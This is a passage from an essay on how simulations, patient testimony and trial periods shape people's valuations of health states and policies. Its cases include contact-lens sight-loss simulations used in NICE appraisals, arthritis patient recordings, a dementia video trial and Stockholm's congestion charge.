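In *Simulation contact lenses for AMD health state utility values in NICE appraisals*, Butt, Crossland and colleagues (2014) describe how NICE instead used the contact-lens values in its appraisals of ranibizumab, first for macular degeneration and later for swelling of the retina caused by diabetes. NICE recommended the drug for both, but for the diabetic swelling it set conditions that included a discount from the manufacturer.

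The choice of values can determine whether a treatment counts as cost-effective. Suppose a hypothetical treatment costs £30,000 and keeps a patient's sight half a logMAR unit better for ten years. On the lens wearers' line, this is worth 0.5 × 0.359 × 10, or about 1.8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), at £16,700 per QALY. On the patients' line, it is worth about 0.44 QALYs, at £69,000 per QALY. NICE usually treats £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as the limit, so the treatment would pass with the lens wearers' values but fail with the patients'.

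Novartis, which supplied ranibizumab to the health service, paid for the contact-lens study, and one of the six researchers worked for the company. Novartis stood to gain if the values rose steeply with better vision, though this doesn't make them wrong.

Butt and colleagues raised the more basic objection that a dot on a contact lens may not produce a blind spot. In macular degeneration, part of the retina stops working and the patient sees nothing in the matching part of the view. A contact lens sits at the front of the eye, where light from every point in view is spread across the whole cornea. The dot blocks only some of the light from each point, so the picture on the retina is darker and more blurred but complete. In a computer model, a dot that blocked 35% of the light left an entire eye chart readable.

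They then put similar lenses on five people with normal sight, three of whom were members of the research team. All five read fewer letters, 17 fewer on average, and their central retinas became less sensitive to light. None had a blind spot, whereas a patient with macular degeneration who took the same test had a large area with no sight.

This small experiment doesn't fully settle what the Sheffield volunteers saw. Macnamara and colleagues point out that a person whose pupil is wider than the dot may see past it. In one of the studies they reviewed, the researchers excluded four participants because the lenses hadn't blocked the centre of their vision. Butt and colleagues don't mention using drops to shrink the Sheffield volunteers' pupils. They measured how well the volunteers read a chart and distinguished shades of grey, but reported no test that maps blind spots. The preview may therefore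 not have shown the volunteers accurately what the condition looks like, let alone what ten years of it would be like.

Butt and colleagues think that the lenses made the disease seem too mild. They cite time trade-off values from patients who could read equally small letters. Those with macular degeneration gave 0.62, while those with cataract, which clouds the whole view, gave 0.71. That is a fair reason to expect lower values from a better simulation. But the lens wearers' values for severe loss were already far below the patients' own, so the lenses may have both understated the disease and been too unpleasant to wear, which would push the values in opposite directions.

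It is also unclear which way a correction would move NICE's decision. The drug's benefit depends on the difference between the values for better and worse sight, so if a truer simulation lowered all the values equally, the benefit would stay the same. For the diabetic condition, the group that reviewed the evidence for NICE estimated that a quality-adjusted life year would cost £16,585 to £39,712 with the lens values and £21,504 to £50,879 with Brown's published values.

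Better optics would not solve the problem of comparing simulated conditions with described ones. NICE has to compare eye drugs with treatments for arthritis, depression and many other conditions. If members of the public experience simulated sight loss but only read about arthritis on a card, the two values come from unequal previews, and sight loss may look worse just because people felt it. Czoski-Murray and colleagues argue that values are comparable if researchers use the same scale, the same valuation technique and similar samples of people, but the test of equal previews suggests that this is not enough.

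### The first day of a loss

Even a perfect simulation of macular degeneration would last only an afternoon, whereas the time trade-off has respondents consider ten years with the condition, most of which come after a person has begun to adapt.

The formula V = 1 − w·b shows how much this could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman who goes blind has a loss of 0.9 at first, which falls steadily to 0.3 over three years as she learns new skills and then stays there. Her average loss over ten years is 0.39. With a weight of 0.8, V is 0.69. Someone who takes the first day as a guide to all ten years would put the loss at 0.9 and answer 0.28.

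Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, tested whether people make this mistake. In two experiments, some college students wore blindfolds for about half an hour while they poured water, sorted coins and found their way through a building. They had canes but no lessons in using them. Lock, in *When walking a mile in their shoes hurts, doesn't help*, adds that the water jug had a closed spout, which the students had to discover by touch. Other students, chosen at random, did the tasks without blindfolds, watched videos of the simulation or only heard about it.

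In two experiments reported in Silverman's *The Perils of Playing Blind*, students who had been blindfolded rated blind people as less capable than other students did, by 0.55 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Across both, 52% of the blindfolded students thought that the average blind person is less able than a sighted person to live independently, compared with 32% of the others.

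The researchers also measured how students expected to adapt to blindness over time, the belief that matters most for a ten-year question. They asked students to imagine going blind and to graph how limiting it would be over the next three years. Silverman (2017) reports in *The Impact of Disability Simulations* that nearly everyone rated the first moments 9 or 10 out of 10. Both groups expected blindness to become less limiting after that, but the blindfolded students expected slower progress and more limitation at the end of the three years.

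This is clear evidence of belief change, which the contact-lens study cannot provide. The Sheffield volunteers reported how hard it was to read a newspaper then, but nobody asked them how well they would manage in year five. If they had drawn the same graph before and after wearing the lenses, the researchers would have known whether the low values came from pessimism about adapting.

It is harder to show whether the blindfolded students' new beliefs were less accurate, because the experiments didn't compare their ratings with how blind people actually live. Silverman, who has been blind since birth, instead cites research on adaptation and a survey of 500 blind adults whose average life satisfaction was well above the middle of the scale. Such self-ratings can reflect changed standards as well as good lives. Still, half an hour in a blindfold without training seems a poor basis for lowering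 one's estimate of what blind people can do after years of practice.

The simulations also change people's mood. In *Crip For A Day*, Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017) report two experiments with students, some of whom had disabilities. In the first, they randomly assigned 60 students to simulate dyslexia, hearing loss or wheelchair use. In the second, 50 students each simulated low vision, hearing loss and dyslexia. Students felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless after the simulations, and more afraid of becoming disabled.

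After simulating impairments, the students studied by Nario-Redmond and colleagues felt more warmth towards disabled people. But in the second experiment they expressed more pity, felt less comfortable about meeting disabled people and were no more willing to interview disabled students for a project on campus access. The researchers compared the same students before and after, with no group that skipped the simulation, so some of the change could come from answering the questions twice. For a welfare question, the main worry is that feeling helpless while answering will influence a person's rating.

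A mood should fade, so a later interview could show how much of the effect was temporary. The evidence is thin. Ma and Mak (2022), in *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs*, combined 12 studies in which people used wheelchairs or crutches. Fear and anxiety rose by 1.51 standard deviations, but this figure comes from only two studies, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice that. In three studies with later follow-ups, stereotypes about disabled people were 0.57 standard deviations lower than before. A researcher who asked only on the day would have missed this improvement.

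The tasks in a simulation may matter more than the equipment. *Disability Simulations* (Silverman, 2017) describes an activity in which trainee therapists learned to move from a chair to a wheelchair and cross the room, then made a sandwich using their weaker hand with the help of some gadgets. The tasks were easy enough for beginners to finish. Afterwards, the trainees thought that people with these disabilities feel happier and healthier than they had previously assumed.

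The blindfold simulation made disability look worse by showing what it is like to have no skills, while the sandwich simulation made it look better by showing what a person can do with a little help. Both showed something true, but neither showed an average day, so whoever designs the tasks influences the answer. A simulation would have to last much longer to cover adaptation properly. Silverman mentions cane-travel instructors who train under a blindfold for at least 400 hours, which would be impractical for members of the public taking a valuation survey.

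### Virtual environments

Computers can solve some of the problems with lenses. Butt and colleagues recommended tracking a person's gaze and blanking out whatever part of a screen she looks at, which produces a blind spot she cannot look around. In 2014 they knew of nobody who had used this method to collect health state values from the public.

Early simulations kept people at a screen, but headsets now let them move about. In *Seeing other perspectives*, Jones, Somoskeöy and colleagues (2020) simulated glaucoma, an eye disease that mostly damages the edges of vision. While a headset altered what they saw, 23 sighted adults looked for a mobile phone in virtual homes and found their way around a real room. On some trials the blind area followed their gaze. Macnamara and colleagues list headaches, nausea and motion sickness as side effects of headsets. If a person puts a value on blindness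 while feeling sick, that value may have the same fault as those from the contact lenses.

A simpler option is to show people pictures. *Health state utilities associated with X-linked retinitis pigmentosa (XLRP)*, a study of an inherited eye disease, used two photographs, which respondents saw both unaltered and altered to match each level of sight loss. A street scene showed how much of the view was gone, and a picture of faces showed how blurred things were. Pictures don't cause headaches and give everyone the same preview, but looking at a blurred face for a few seconds doesn't show people how long it takes to read a food label with impaired sight.

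Environmental economists have gone further than health researchers in comparing virtual previews with ordinary surveys. In *Virtual experiments and environmental policy* (2009), Fiore, Harrison and colleagues let people watch forest fires in a virtual landscape before deciding whether to pay for controlled burning, which clears undergrowth and makes later fires less severe. They concluded that people's choices reflected more accurate beliefs in the virtual forest than in something more like a standard survey. The first two tests require this kind of evidence, which the researchers could collect because they could check people's beliefs against a computer model of the fires.

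In *Reducing gain–loss asymmetry* (2009), Bateman, Day and colleagues studied how people value changes in land use. People tend to demand more for a loss than they would pay for a gain, as with the mugs described earlier. This gap was smaller when people saw the changes in a virtual landscape than when they read about them in the usual form. One explanation is that people fall back on a general dislike of losses when they can't picture what the figures mean. If so, the virtual landscape helped them understand the options.

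More consistent answers aren't necessarily better informed. A virtual landscape shows fields and woods well but doesn't show a farmer's income, so it may lead people to give more weight to scenery. That change in values, or just in attention, could also make their answers more consistent. To distinguish it from better understanding, researchers would need to ask people factual questions about the land as well as how much they would pay.

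These results carry over to welfare questions only in part. A model can calculate how far a fire spreads, and a viewer's belief about it is right or wrong. How good a person's life is in the fifth year after she loses her sight depends on what she has learned to do and what she has come to care about. A headset could show her kitchen in that year, with raised marks on the cooker, but the designer would first have to decide how well she has learned to cook.

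## Reports from people who have lived the change

Someone who has had a disease for ten years can describe what the tenth year is like, which a person cannot learn from half an hour in a blindfold. Some researchers play such reports to members of the public before a valuation. Others test whether a stranger's report predicts a person's feelings better than that person's own imagination does.

### Recordings of people with arthritis

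In *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*, McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain (2010) interviewed 200 adults from two South Yorkshire towns about mild, moderate and severe rheumatoid arthritis, which makes the joints inflamed, painful and stiff. Without mentioning arthritis, cards described how well a person in each state could bend down, climb five steps, lift a full cup and get out of a chair, and how much pain they had. In the severe state, the person cannot climb the steps and has extreme pain. Participants rated the states on a scale and then did a time trade-off over 25 years.

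The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to each of two groups. The first group valued the states, listened to three recordings of women with arthritis, discussed each with the interviewer, and valued the states again. The second group heard the recordings before valuing anything.

The woman in the first recording had hidden her pain from her family, and on one evening out took five minutes to get up from her chair. The second had taken up swimming and within a few months could swim a mile. The third thought a person can fight arthritis, give in to it or come to terms with it, and recommended coming to terms with it.

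| State | First group, before recordings | First group, after recordings | Second group, first answer | Patients in an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Moderate | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Severe | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

These are time trade-off values, and all three rises in the first group were statistically significant. The contact lenses seem to have lowered values, while the recordings raised them. For the severe state, the recordings closed about two fifths of the gap between the public's values and patients' values. There was no such gap for the mild state, and people ended up valuing it more highly than patients did.

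Individual reactions varied a lot. In *The effect of disease adaptation information on general population values* (McTaggart-Cowan, 2010), the standard deviation of the change in the severe state was 0.34, twice the average change.

The before-and-after rise may also overstate the recordings' effect, because people were answering the same questions for a second time. Comparing the two groups' first answers gives a cleaner estimate, since only the second group had heard the recordings by then. The second group's answers were higher by 0.06 for the mild state, 0.02 for the moderate and 0.11 for the severe, but answers varied so much that each of these differences could be due to chance. Interim results from 156 participants, reported in *The Impact of Disease Adaptation on General Population Values* (McTaggart-Cowan, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2009), showed a difference only for the mild state,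 and only by a lenient statistical standard.

The researchers also compared the first group's second answers with the second group's first answers. These did not differ significantly, which suggested that people had not raised their values just to please the interviewer. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues accept that this isn't conclusive. Both groups had just discussed the same hopeful recordings with an interviewer, so both may have felt the same pressure to sound hopeful.

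### Learning about arthritis or following a cue

Younger and healthier people raised their values most. After adjustment for other factors, people over 60 raised theirs by 0.11 less than people under 30, and the healthiest participants raised theirs by 0.06 more than the least healthy. Before adjustment, people who had arthritis raised their values by 0.08 less than people with no experience of illness. McTaggart-Cowan, O'Cathain and colleagues later concluded in *Using mixed methods research to explore the effect of an adaptation exercise* (2012) that people with little experience of disease change their answers because they realize they could cope.

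A change in beliefs would produce this pattern, since people who know the least about illness have the most to learn. But the statistical model explained only 9% of the variation in the changes. People who found the valuation task easy also raised their values more, which suggests that some of the change came from getting used to the task.

The researchers did not measure beliefs before the recordings. Afterwards they asked the first group whether they agreed with statements, for example that the session had helped them realise that life with arthritis could still be good. A polite listener would probably agree with such statements. There is also a small sign that people changed how they reported their judgements. Their rating-scale scores for full health and for their own health each rose by 0.02, although the recordings gave no information about either. Scores for the arthritis states rose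 by 0.04 to 0.07.

A listener might also have applied a true account to the wrong condition. The swimmer could do far more than the person on the severe card, who has great difficulty lifting a cup. Anyone who pictured the swimmer while valuing the severe state was valuing a milder disease, not adaptation to the severe one. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They add that the first group did not know until the second valuation that the cards described arthritis, and the name alone may have changed how bad the states seemed.

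For *A qualitative study exploring the general population's perception of rheumatoid arthritis*, McTaggart-Cowan, O'Cathain and colleagues (2009) played the same recordings to 12 people and interviewed them. At the end, they showed participants their own values beside patients' values and asked them to explain the differences, which resembles asking people whether they stand by an answer. One woman said the patients' values made her feel she had been "mardy", meaning moody, and she asked herself whether she would really give up so much life because of pain. A healthy man preferred to keep his own scores because he didn't have to cope with the condition. Another man said his view of arthritis hadn't changed, but he had understood the task better the second time.

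Half of the participants, including the woman, saw the patients' values before giving their second valuation, so it is hard to tell whether they learned something or followed a cue. The patients' values are real evidence about life with arthritis, unlike the list of price ranges that influenced students' valuations of lottery tickets. But participants could also take them as the correct answer to a difficult question.

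In the larger study, the second group saw patients' values between their two valuations, and all three of the group's averages then moved towards those values. The average rose from 0.36 to 0.42 for the severe state and from 0.66 to 0.70 for the moderate state, but fell from 0.87 to 0.84 for the mild state. Only the severe change was statistically significant, so the pattern may be chance. It could also arise if people copied the patients, or if they learned that mild arthritis is harder to live with than it sounds. Researchers could test these two explanations by telling half the participants that the same numbers came from other members of the public. If those participants moved just as far towards the numbers, they would probably be following a cue.

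*Sick but satisfied* describes a different way to pass on patients' views, which is to add a level of satisfaction to descriptions of poor health. People chose between a longer life in the described state and a shorter one in full health. The paper reports that high satisfaction made them more willing to choose the longer life, and low satisfaction made them less willing. For extreme pain, adding low satisfaction made no significant difference, perhaps because people had already assumed it. This suggests that people used the satisfaction level as information, since a mere cue should have changed those answers too. But respondents who are told how satisfied patients are may mostly be passing on the patients' own judgment, in which case an agency that wanted the public's values would get patients' values secondhand.

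### Thinking about adaptation without a witness

People can consider adaptation without hearing from anyone who has adapted. In *Disability and sunshine* (2005), Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson asked participants to recall an upsetting event in their own lives and how their feelings about it had changed over time. Participants who did this rated quality of life with paraplegia (paralysis of the legs) higher.

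Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) tested a similar exercise with a person trade-off in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*. This method asks how many people in one condition a health programme would have to save to be as good as saving a given number of people in another. Participants compared saving healthy people with saving people who already had paraplegia, and with saving people who would be left with it. The exercise raised the value participants placed on saving both groups with paraplegia relative to saving healthy people, and reduced the difference between the two paraplegia groups to about 2%.

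Over a lifetime, someone newly paralysed and someone paralysed years ago face much the same condition, except that one of them still has to go through the change. People who treat the two very differently are probably focusing on the first months, a mistake that the blindfold made worse. The exercise seems to have directed their attention to the years after that, which may explain the smaller difference.

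The effect did not carry over to the methods that health agencies use most. In a 2008 follow-up, Damschroder and colleagues had people value paraplegia, below-the-knee amputation, a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body) and severe pain, using the time trade-off and the standard gamble, in which people say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. The exercise made no significant difference to the values they gave. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues suggest that the exercise was too general, because people who recall getting over a setback may not apply the lesson to life with a colostomy. People may also have good reason not to apply it, since recovering from a bereavement is little evidence of whether anyone gets used to severe pain.

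General information about a disease may not help either. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues cite a study in which an education session about tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears, did not change people's valuations. Recordings may work better because they are specific, or because a likeable speaker is more persuasive. An experiment could test this by giving some people a recording and others a plain list of the same facts.

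Asking people to remember a loss of their own that they got over avoids the problem of choosing whose reports to show them, but it encourages them to expect recovery. A balanced exercise would also ask about a loss they never got over.

### When another person's report predicts better than imagination

None of these studies followed participants to see whether their new expectations were right. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues could check this because they used events that lasted minutes. They compared simulation (imagining an event from a description) with what they call surrogation (relying on how someone else felt). Bownds (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, reproduces their abstract and conclusions, and National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes the procedures.

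In the first experiment, each of 33 female students went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Beforehand, some women saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment, then received the information she had not yet seen, went on the date and rated it. Predictions based on the other woman's report had about half the error of those based on the photograph and profile.

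In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that someone would supposedly use to sort them into one of three personality types. Half of them read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The others knew only how one earlier student had felt on receiving the least flattering type. The researchers then gave everyone that type. Students who had relied on the earlier student's report predicted their own feelings with 63% less error.

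Most of the women in the first experiment did not expect this result. Of these women, 75% thought the profile would have helped them predict their date more accurately, and 84% thought a profile would serve them better for a future date. People who hear patients talk about arthritis may be similarly reluctant to let a stranger's experience override their own guess.

Relying on other people's reports of an event (surrogation) predicts a person's reaction better than imagining the event (simulation) when people react alike and imagine badly. Suppose people's reactions have a standard deviation of s. Forecasting one person's reaction from another randomly chosen person's report then gives a typical error of √2 × s, because both people may differ from the average. Using the average of n reports reduces the error to s × √(1 + 1/n).

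If s is 15 points on a 100-point scale, a prediction based on one report is typically off by 21 points, and a prediction based on ten reports is typically off by 16. Someone whose own imagination is typically off by 20 points does slightly better than they would using one report, but worse than they would using ten. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* gives "What's your favorite number?" as an extreme example of a question where asking others is useless.

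The experiments pass the accuracy test, with some reservations. The first had predictions from only 25 of the women, all of whom had seen another woman's rating by the time they met the man. If that rating influenced how much they enjoyed the date, or how they scored it, the rating would look like a better forecast than it was.

Gilbert's team has since extended the work. His publication list at Harvard University, *Scientific Papers & Chapters (by topic)*, includes two papers from 2015, one subtitled "Asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend" and one about ignoring other people's opinions in different cultures. The papers come from overlapping groups of researchers, so they would not count as independent replications.

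People's experiences of ten years with the same disease probably vary more than their reactions to the same five-minute speed date, so one person's report is a less reliable guide. But healthy people may also imagine illness much less accurately than they imagine a date. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared healthy people with dialysis patients, who need a machine to clean their blood. It recorded both groups' moods repeatedly during daily life and found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Healthy people asked to imagine being on dialysis did not predict this. For dialysis, a patient's report should therefore be a better guide than imagination, at least to mood. Mood is only part of what a time trade-off measures, however, and a patient in a good mood may still give up years of life to be free of the machine.

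### A video of advanced dementia

Someone with advanced dementia cannot report what it is like, so researchers have shown people what the condition looks like from the outside. Angelo Volandes, an American doctor, and his colleagues made a two-minute video of an 80-year-old woman in a nursing home. She doesn't respond when her daughters talk to her, she cannot walk, and someone feeds her puréed food by hand.

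In a trial published in 2009, *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, 200 people aged 65 or over heard a spoken description of advanced dementia, and 94 of them, chosen at random, also watched a video. They then chose the care they would want if they reached that state: treatment to prolong life, a limited set of treatments, or comfort care, which relieves symptoms without trying to extend life. Of those who heard only the description, 64% chose comfort care and 14% chose treatment to prolong life. Of those who also watched the video, 86% chose comfort care and 4% chose treatment to prolong life.

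When the researchers asked again six weeks later, 29% of the people they reached from the description group had changed their choice, compared with 6% from the video group. The video group was also more consistent on a measure of agreement that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect, scoring 0.79 against the description group's 0.35. So the difference isn't simply because nearly everyone in the video group had picked the same option.

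The video therefore does well on the retest. The arthritis recordings had no comparable test, because people valued the arthritis states twice within one interview. A passing mood cannot easily explain choices that last six weeks, though their lasting that long doesn't show that they were well informed.

The video shows what the woman has lost, but viewers have to infer how she feels from her face and her silence. Some may take her lack of response for misery or for an absence of feeling. A film of another patient enjoying music could be equally truthful and might lead to different choices. Viewers also saw the disease but not the treatments they were choosing between, such as resuscitation or a feeding tube.

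The trial asked about care rather than welfare, and people's choices about care can depend on other things too. A person may choose comfort care because she thinks life with the condition would be bad, but also to spare her daughters or to be remembered as she was. For questions about welfare, the results are evidence only that seeing a condition can change what people want and make their choices more stable.

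### Choosing the witnesses

The arithmetic above applies to witnesses picked at random, but those available are rarely a random sample. Suppose they are on average 20 points happier than others with the same condition. If reactions vary as much as before, ten of their reports would give a typical error of 25 points instead of 16, and a thousand would give nearly the same error, because adding witnesses reduces chance error but not bias.

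Interviews with long-term dialysis patients are subject to survival bias, because people who find dialysis unbearable can stop treatment, and most then die within weeks. Researchers therefore hear mainly from those who found it tolerable. Relying on volunteers also introduces bias. The arthritis recordings came from a website meant to inform and support patients, and McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues say that its material may lean towards the positive. They put the struggling woman first to balance this, but that order made the story improve as it went on. An attentive listener could also work out that she had been ill for only a year and might do better later.

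How long a witness has been ill affects the report, though not always as expected. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* tentatively concludes that people early in rehabilitation for spinal cord injuries already allow for adaptation when they answer time trade-off questions. A recently injured person may therefore be a better witness than her present mood suggests. The limits of memory are also a reason to prefer recent experience. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) advises anyone considering a cruise to ask someone who has just got off the boat.

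The person reporting also needs to have lived through the same change. In *Happily hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed people with colostomies for six months and found that they adapted to a permanent colostomy but not to a temporary one. People who expected a surgeon to reverse the colostomy could treat it as an interruption, so their reports would be a poor guide to living with a permanent one.

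*Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment* notes that people disabled from birth adapt better than those who become disabled later. A man who has always used a wheelchair is an excellent witness for welfare questions about living that way, but not for questions about the change, because he has never experienced what it is like to stop walking at 50.

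To measure how far people recover after a disability, researchers need to know how they felt before it. According to The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability*, most studies of adaptation started only after the disability, and those with earlier data found less complete recovery. Someone who accurately reports feeling better every year may still be less happy than before the disability.

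Some people who have lived the change have a reason to favour one answer. A patient who chose a risky operation may find it painful to admit that it was a mistake, and a patient campaigning for access to a drug may stress how bad life is without it. A researcher can reduce this bias by including people who had the change forced on them.

A better set of recordings would start with a random sample from a patient register, including people who are doing badly. The researcher would tell listeners how common each kind of experience is, and ask witnesses what they did yesterday as well as how good their lives are. Different listeners could hear different samples, which would show how much their answers depend on which witnesses they hear. Witnesses invented by an AI would need the same check.

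### Discounting what disabled people report

Even well-chosen witnesses help little if listeners don't believe them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that people often dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. When a disabled woman says that her disability does not make her life worse, others may conclude that she has lowered her expectations or is hiding her unhappiness. Barnes treats this as a form of testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving a speaker too little credence because of prejudice against the speaker's group.

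She argues that explaining such reports away is often circular. A listener who calls the woman's contentment a mere adaptation to a bad situation has already assumed that the situation is bad, so he can't use her supposed mistake to show that disability makes life worse. Comparing the woman to a contented slave has the same problem, because the badness of disability is the point in dispute, whereas the case against slavery doesn't depend on first deciding that contented slaves are mistaken.

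Even if Barnes's argument is right, there can be independent grounds for doubting a report, such as when a patient's account of last month conflicts with the diary she kept at the time. *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, a review of research on patients and healthy people, concludes that patients misreport their well-being and healthy people mispredict it. A listener who doubts patients because of these findings should doubt his own guess at least as much.

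The same standard has to apply to bad reports. The patients with severe macular degeneration valued their own sight much less than the public did, and few people would say they had adapted too well to judge. If listeners accept reports of suffering at face value but look for hidden explanations whenever a disabled person says that life is good, the testimony can only make their answers more negative. Researchers could measure this by playing people equally detailed good and bad accounts from the same patients and asking how far they believe each one.

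## Trial periods before the question is put

People who distrust a witness may still trust their own experience, which they can sometimes get by trying a change for a while. A city can charge drivers for seven months and then hold a vote. An employer can give everyone Fridays off until the summer, and a surgeon can put in a temporary device before a permanent one.

Unlike a simulation, a trial has real consequences. The driver pays the charge with her own money, and the office worker has to finish the week's work by Thursday. People also experience the change alongside the school runs and suppers that they tend to forget when they read a description. If the trial lasts for months, they have time to adapt. The students who wore blindfolds for half an hour had too little time to learn to use a cane, but a commuter who faces a new charge in January can find another route by February.

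A trial still leaves out late effects, such as an implant that stops relieving pain in its fourth year. It also leaves out the effects of knowing that a change is permanent. A worker who may lose her free Fridays in July won't enrol on a three-year Friday course, so she misses part of what a permanent change would give her. Expecting a change to end may also hold back adaptation, as it seems to have done for the people with temporary colostomies. But people may bear a hardship more easily if they know when it will stop. A trial can therefore make the permanent change look worse or better than it would be.

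### The Stockholm congestion charge

On 3 January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers who crossed the boundary of the inner city. According to TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*, each crossing cost €1 to €2 depending on the time of day, up to €6 a day. The city's mayor had promised voters no road tolls, but the Green party then demanded a trial in exchange for supporting the national government, and the mayor's party agreed.

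In *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, Eliasson (2014) compared six surveys in which residents said how they would vote in a referendum on Stockholm's congestion charge. TransportXtra calls him the architect of the scheme, so he was not a neutral observer.

| Date | The charge at the time | Support, excluding "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planned | 43% |
| 2005 | About to start | 34% |
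| April 2006 | On trial for four months | 53% |
| September 2006 (referendum) | Switched off | 53% |
| December 2007 | Back for four months | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent | 68% |

The samples differ slightly because the 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was usually three points higher than in the county as a whole. Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) puts support among city voters just before the trial at 43%, so the size of the increase is uncertain. On either figure, majority opinion shifted from opposing the charge to supporting it within months.

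Perhaps residents changed their minds because they saw the benefits. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30% to 50%. *The Stockholm congestion-charging trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2009) says that the public could notice the shorter travel times and that this was "pivotal" to the change in attitudes.

By 2014 Eliasson no longer thought this could be the main explanation. In the surveys, residents' belief in the charge's benefits for congestion rose only a little in 2006 and had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Among people who believed the charge had "some benefits", support rose from a low of 35% to a peak of 77%. Support more than tripled even among those who thought the charge had no effect.

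Beliefs about congestion therefore changed much less than support did. Belief change is still possible, because residents may have learned other things or come to mean something different by "some benefits". Support can also affect belief. In KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, the transport researcher Maria Börjesson describes a feedback loop in which people who like the charge become more willing to believe that it works.

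Residents may also have overestimated the costs. Before the trial, people expected crowded trains, jams on the ring roads and technical failures, but little of this happened. They also found it hard to predict how they would adjust. In 2004, 23% of car owners expected to drive across the boundary less often, and in 2006, with the charge in force, 24% said that they did. Eliasson calculates that such answers imply a fall in traffic of 5% to 10%, but private car trips fell by about 30%, so drivers apparently did not notice about three quarters of the reduction.

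People who don't notice giving up a trip probably don't miss it much. This may help explain why support rose from 15% to 53% among people who often paid the charge. But it doesn't explain why support followed the same pattern among people who never paid, including those without a car.

A third possibility is that people resist change in either direction. If they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, they can oppose a charge before it starts and defend it afterwards without having learned anything or changed their values. Suppose a €1.50 charge saves a driver time she values at €1, and she counts every loss double. Before the charge, she compares a gain of €1 with a loss that feels like €3, so she votes no. Once she is used to it, scrapping the charge would save her €1.50, but she would lose time that now feels worth €2, so she votes to keep it.

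The timing of the referendum partly tests this explanation. The city switched off the charge on 31 July, traffic "almost rebounded", and people voted seven weeks later. If they simply favoured whatever was in force, opposition should have returned, but 53% voted yes, the same share as in the April survey. The comparison is rough because the survey covered the county and the referendum only the city, and seven weeks may be too short for people to get used to free roads again.

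Eliasson prefers an explanation based on how people form opinions about unfamiliar policies. Most people have no settled view of road pricing, so they base one on their view of something that seems similar, such as a tax or an environmental measure. The share of newspaper articles about the charge that were negative fell from 39% before the trial to 22% once it was under way, while the positive share rose from 3% to 42%. After the vote, politicians of all parties accepted the charge and assigned the revenue to a new motorway, signalling to drivers that the charge was not a campaign against them. On this account, people were constructing their preferences, as Slovic describes, and the trial was only part of what they drew on. Eliasson admits that no single explanation is conclusive.

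Comparisons with other cities suggest that experience of a congestion charge matters. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) reports much higher support in Stockholm than in two cities without a charge, even after adjustment for other influences. Attitudes had been similar before Stockholm introduced its charge. *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment, points out that Edinburgh voted before any charge was in effect and rejected it. These comparisons don't show why experience matters, because trials were not assigned to cities at random and each city's politics were different.

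These surveys recorded how people would vote on the policy, which is only indirect evidence of how well their lives were going. A resident may vote yes because she wants other people to have cleaner air, or no because the mayor broke a promise, regardless of how the charge affects her own daily life.

The surveys suggest that asking people afterwards whether a trial changed their minds is unreliable. In 2006, 29% of voters said they had become more positive that year. In December 2007, only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006, although the share who intended to vote yes had risen by 19 points between the 2005 and 2006 surveys. Many had evidently forgotten their earlier opinion. Researchers who want to show people their old and new answers and ask which they endorse therefore need to record the old answer before the trial begins.

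### The four-day working week

Trials of a shorter working week come closer to a welfare question because employees rate their own well-being before and after. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* describes the usual arrangement as "100–80–100", which means full pay for 80% of the hours and the same output as before.

The largest study, Fan, Schor and colleagues' *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being*, followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries. The organisations first reorganised work to make it more efficient, then tried a four-day week for six months without cutting pay. Employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction, and better mental and physical health. Stress also fell, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*,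 although the researchers had worried that people would rush to fit five days' work into four and feel worse.

Employees' ratings might have improved anyway, for example because of the season or because people answer differently the second time. The study therefore included 12 companies that kept their usual hours. Common Dreams' *Largest Trial Yet Finds Four-Day Workweek Boosts Worker Well-Being* quotes the researchers' finding that these companies did not show the same pattern.

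The review *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* lists no comparison group for the 2022 British pilot of a shorter week, which involved 61 companies and about 2,900 staff. It reports that 1,967 people answered the first survey and 1,682 the last. If those who disliked the shorter week were less likely to answer, the results would look too good. In Iceland, by contrast, researchers compared 2,500 workers on shorter hours with 354 others.

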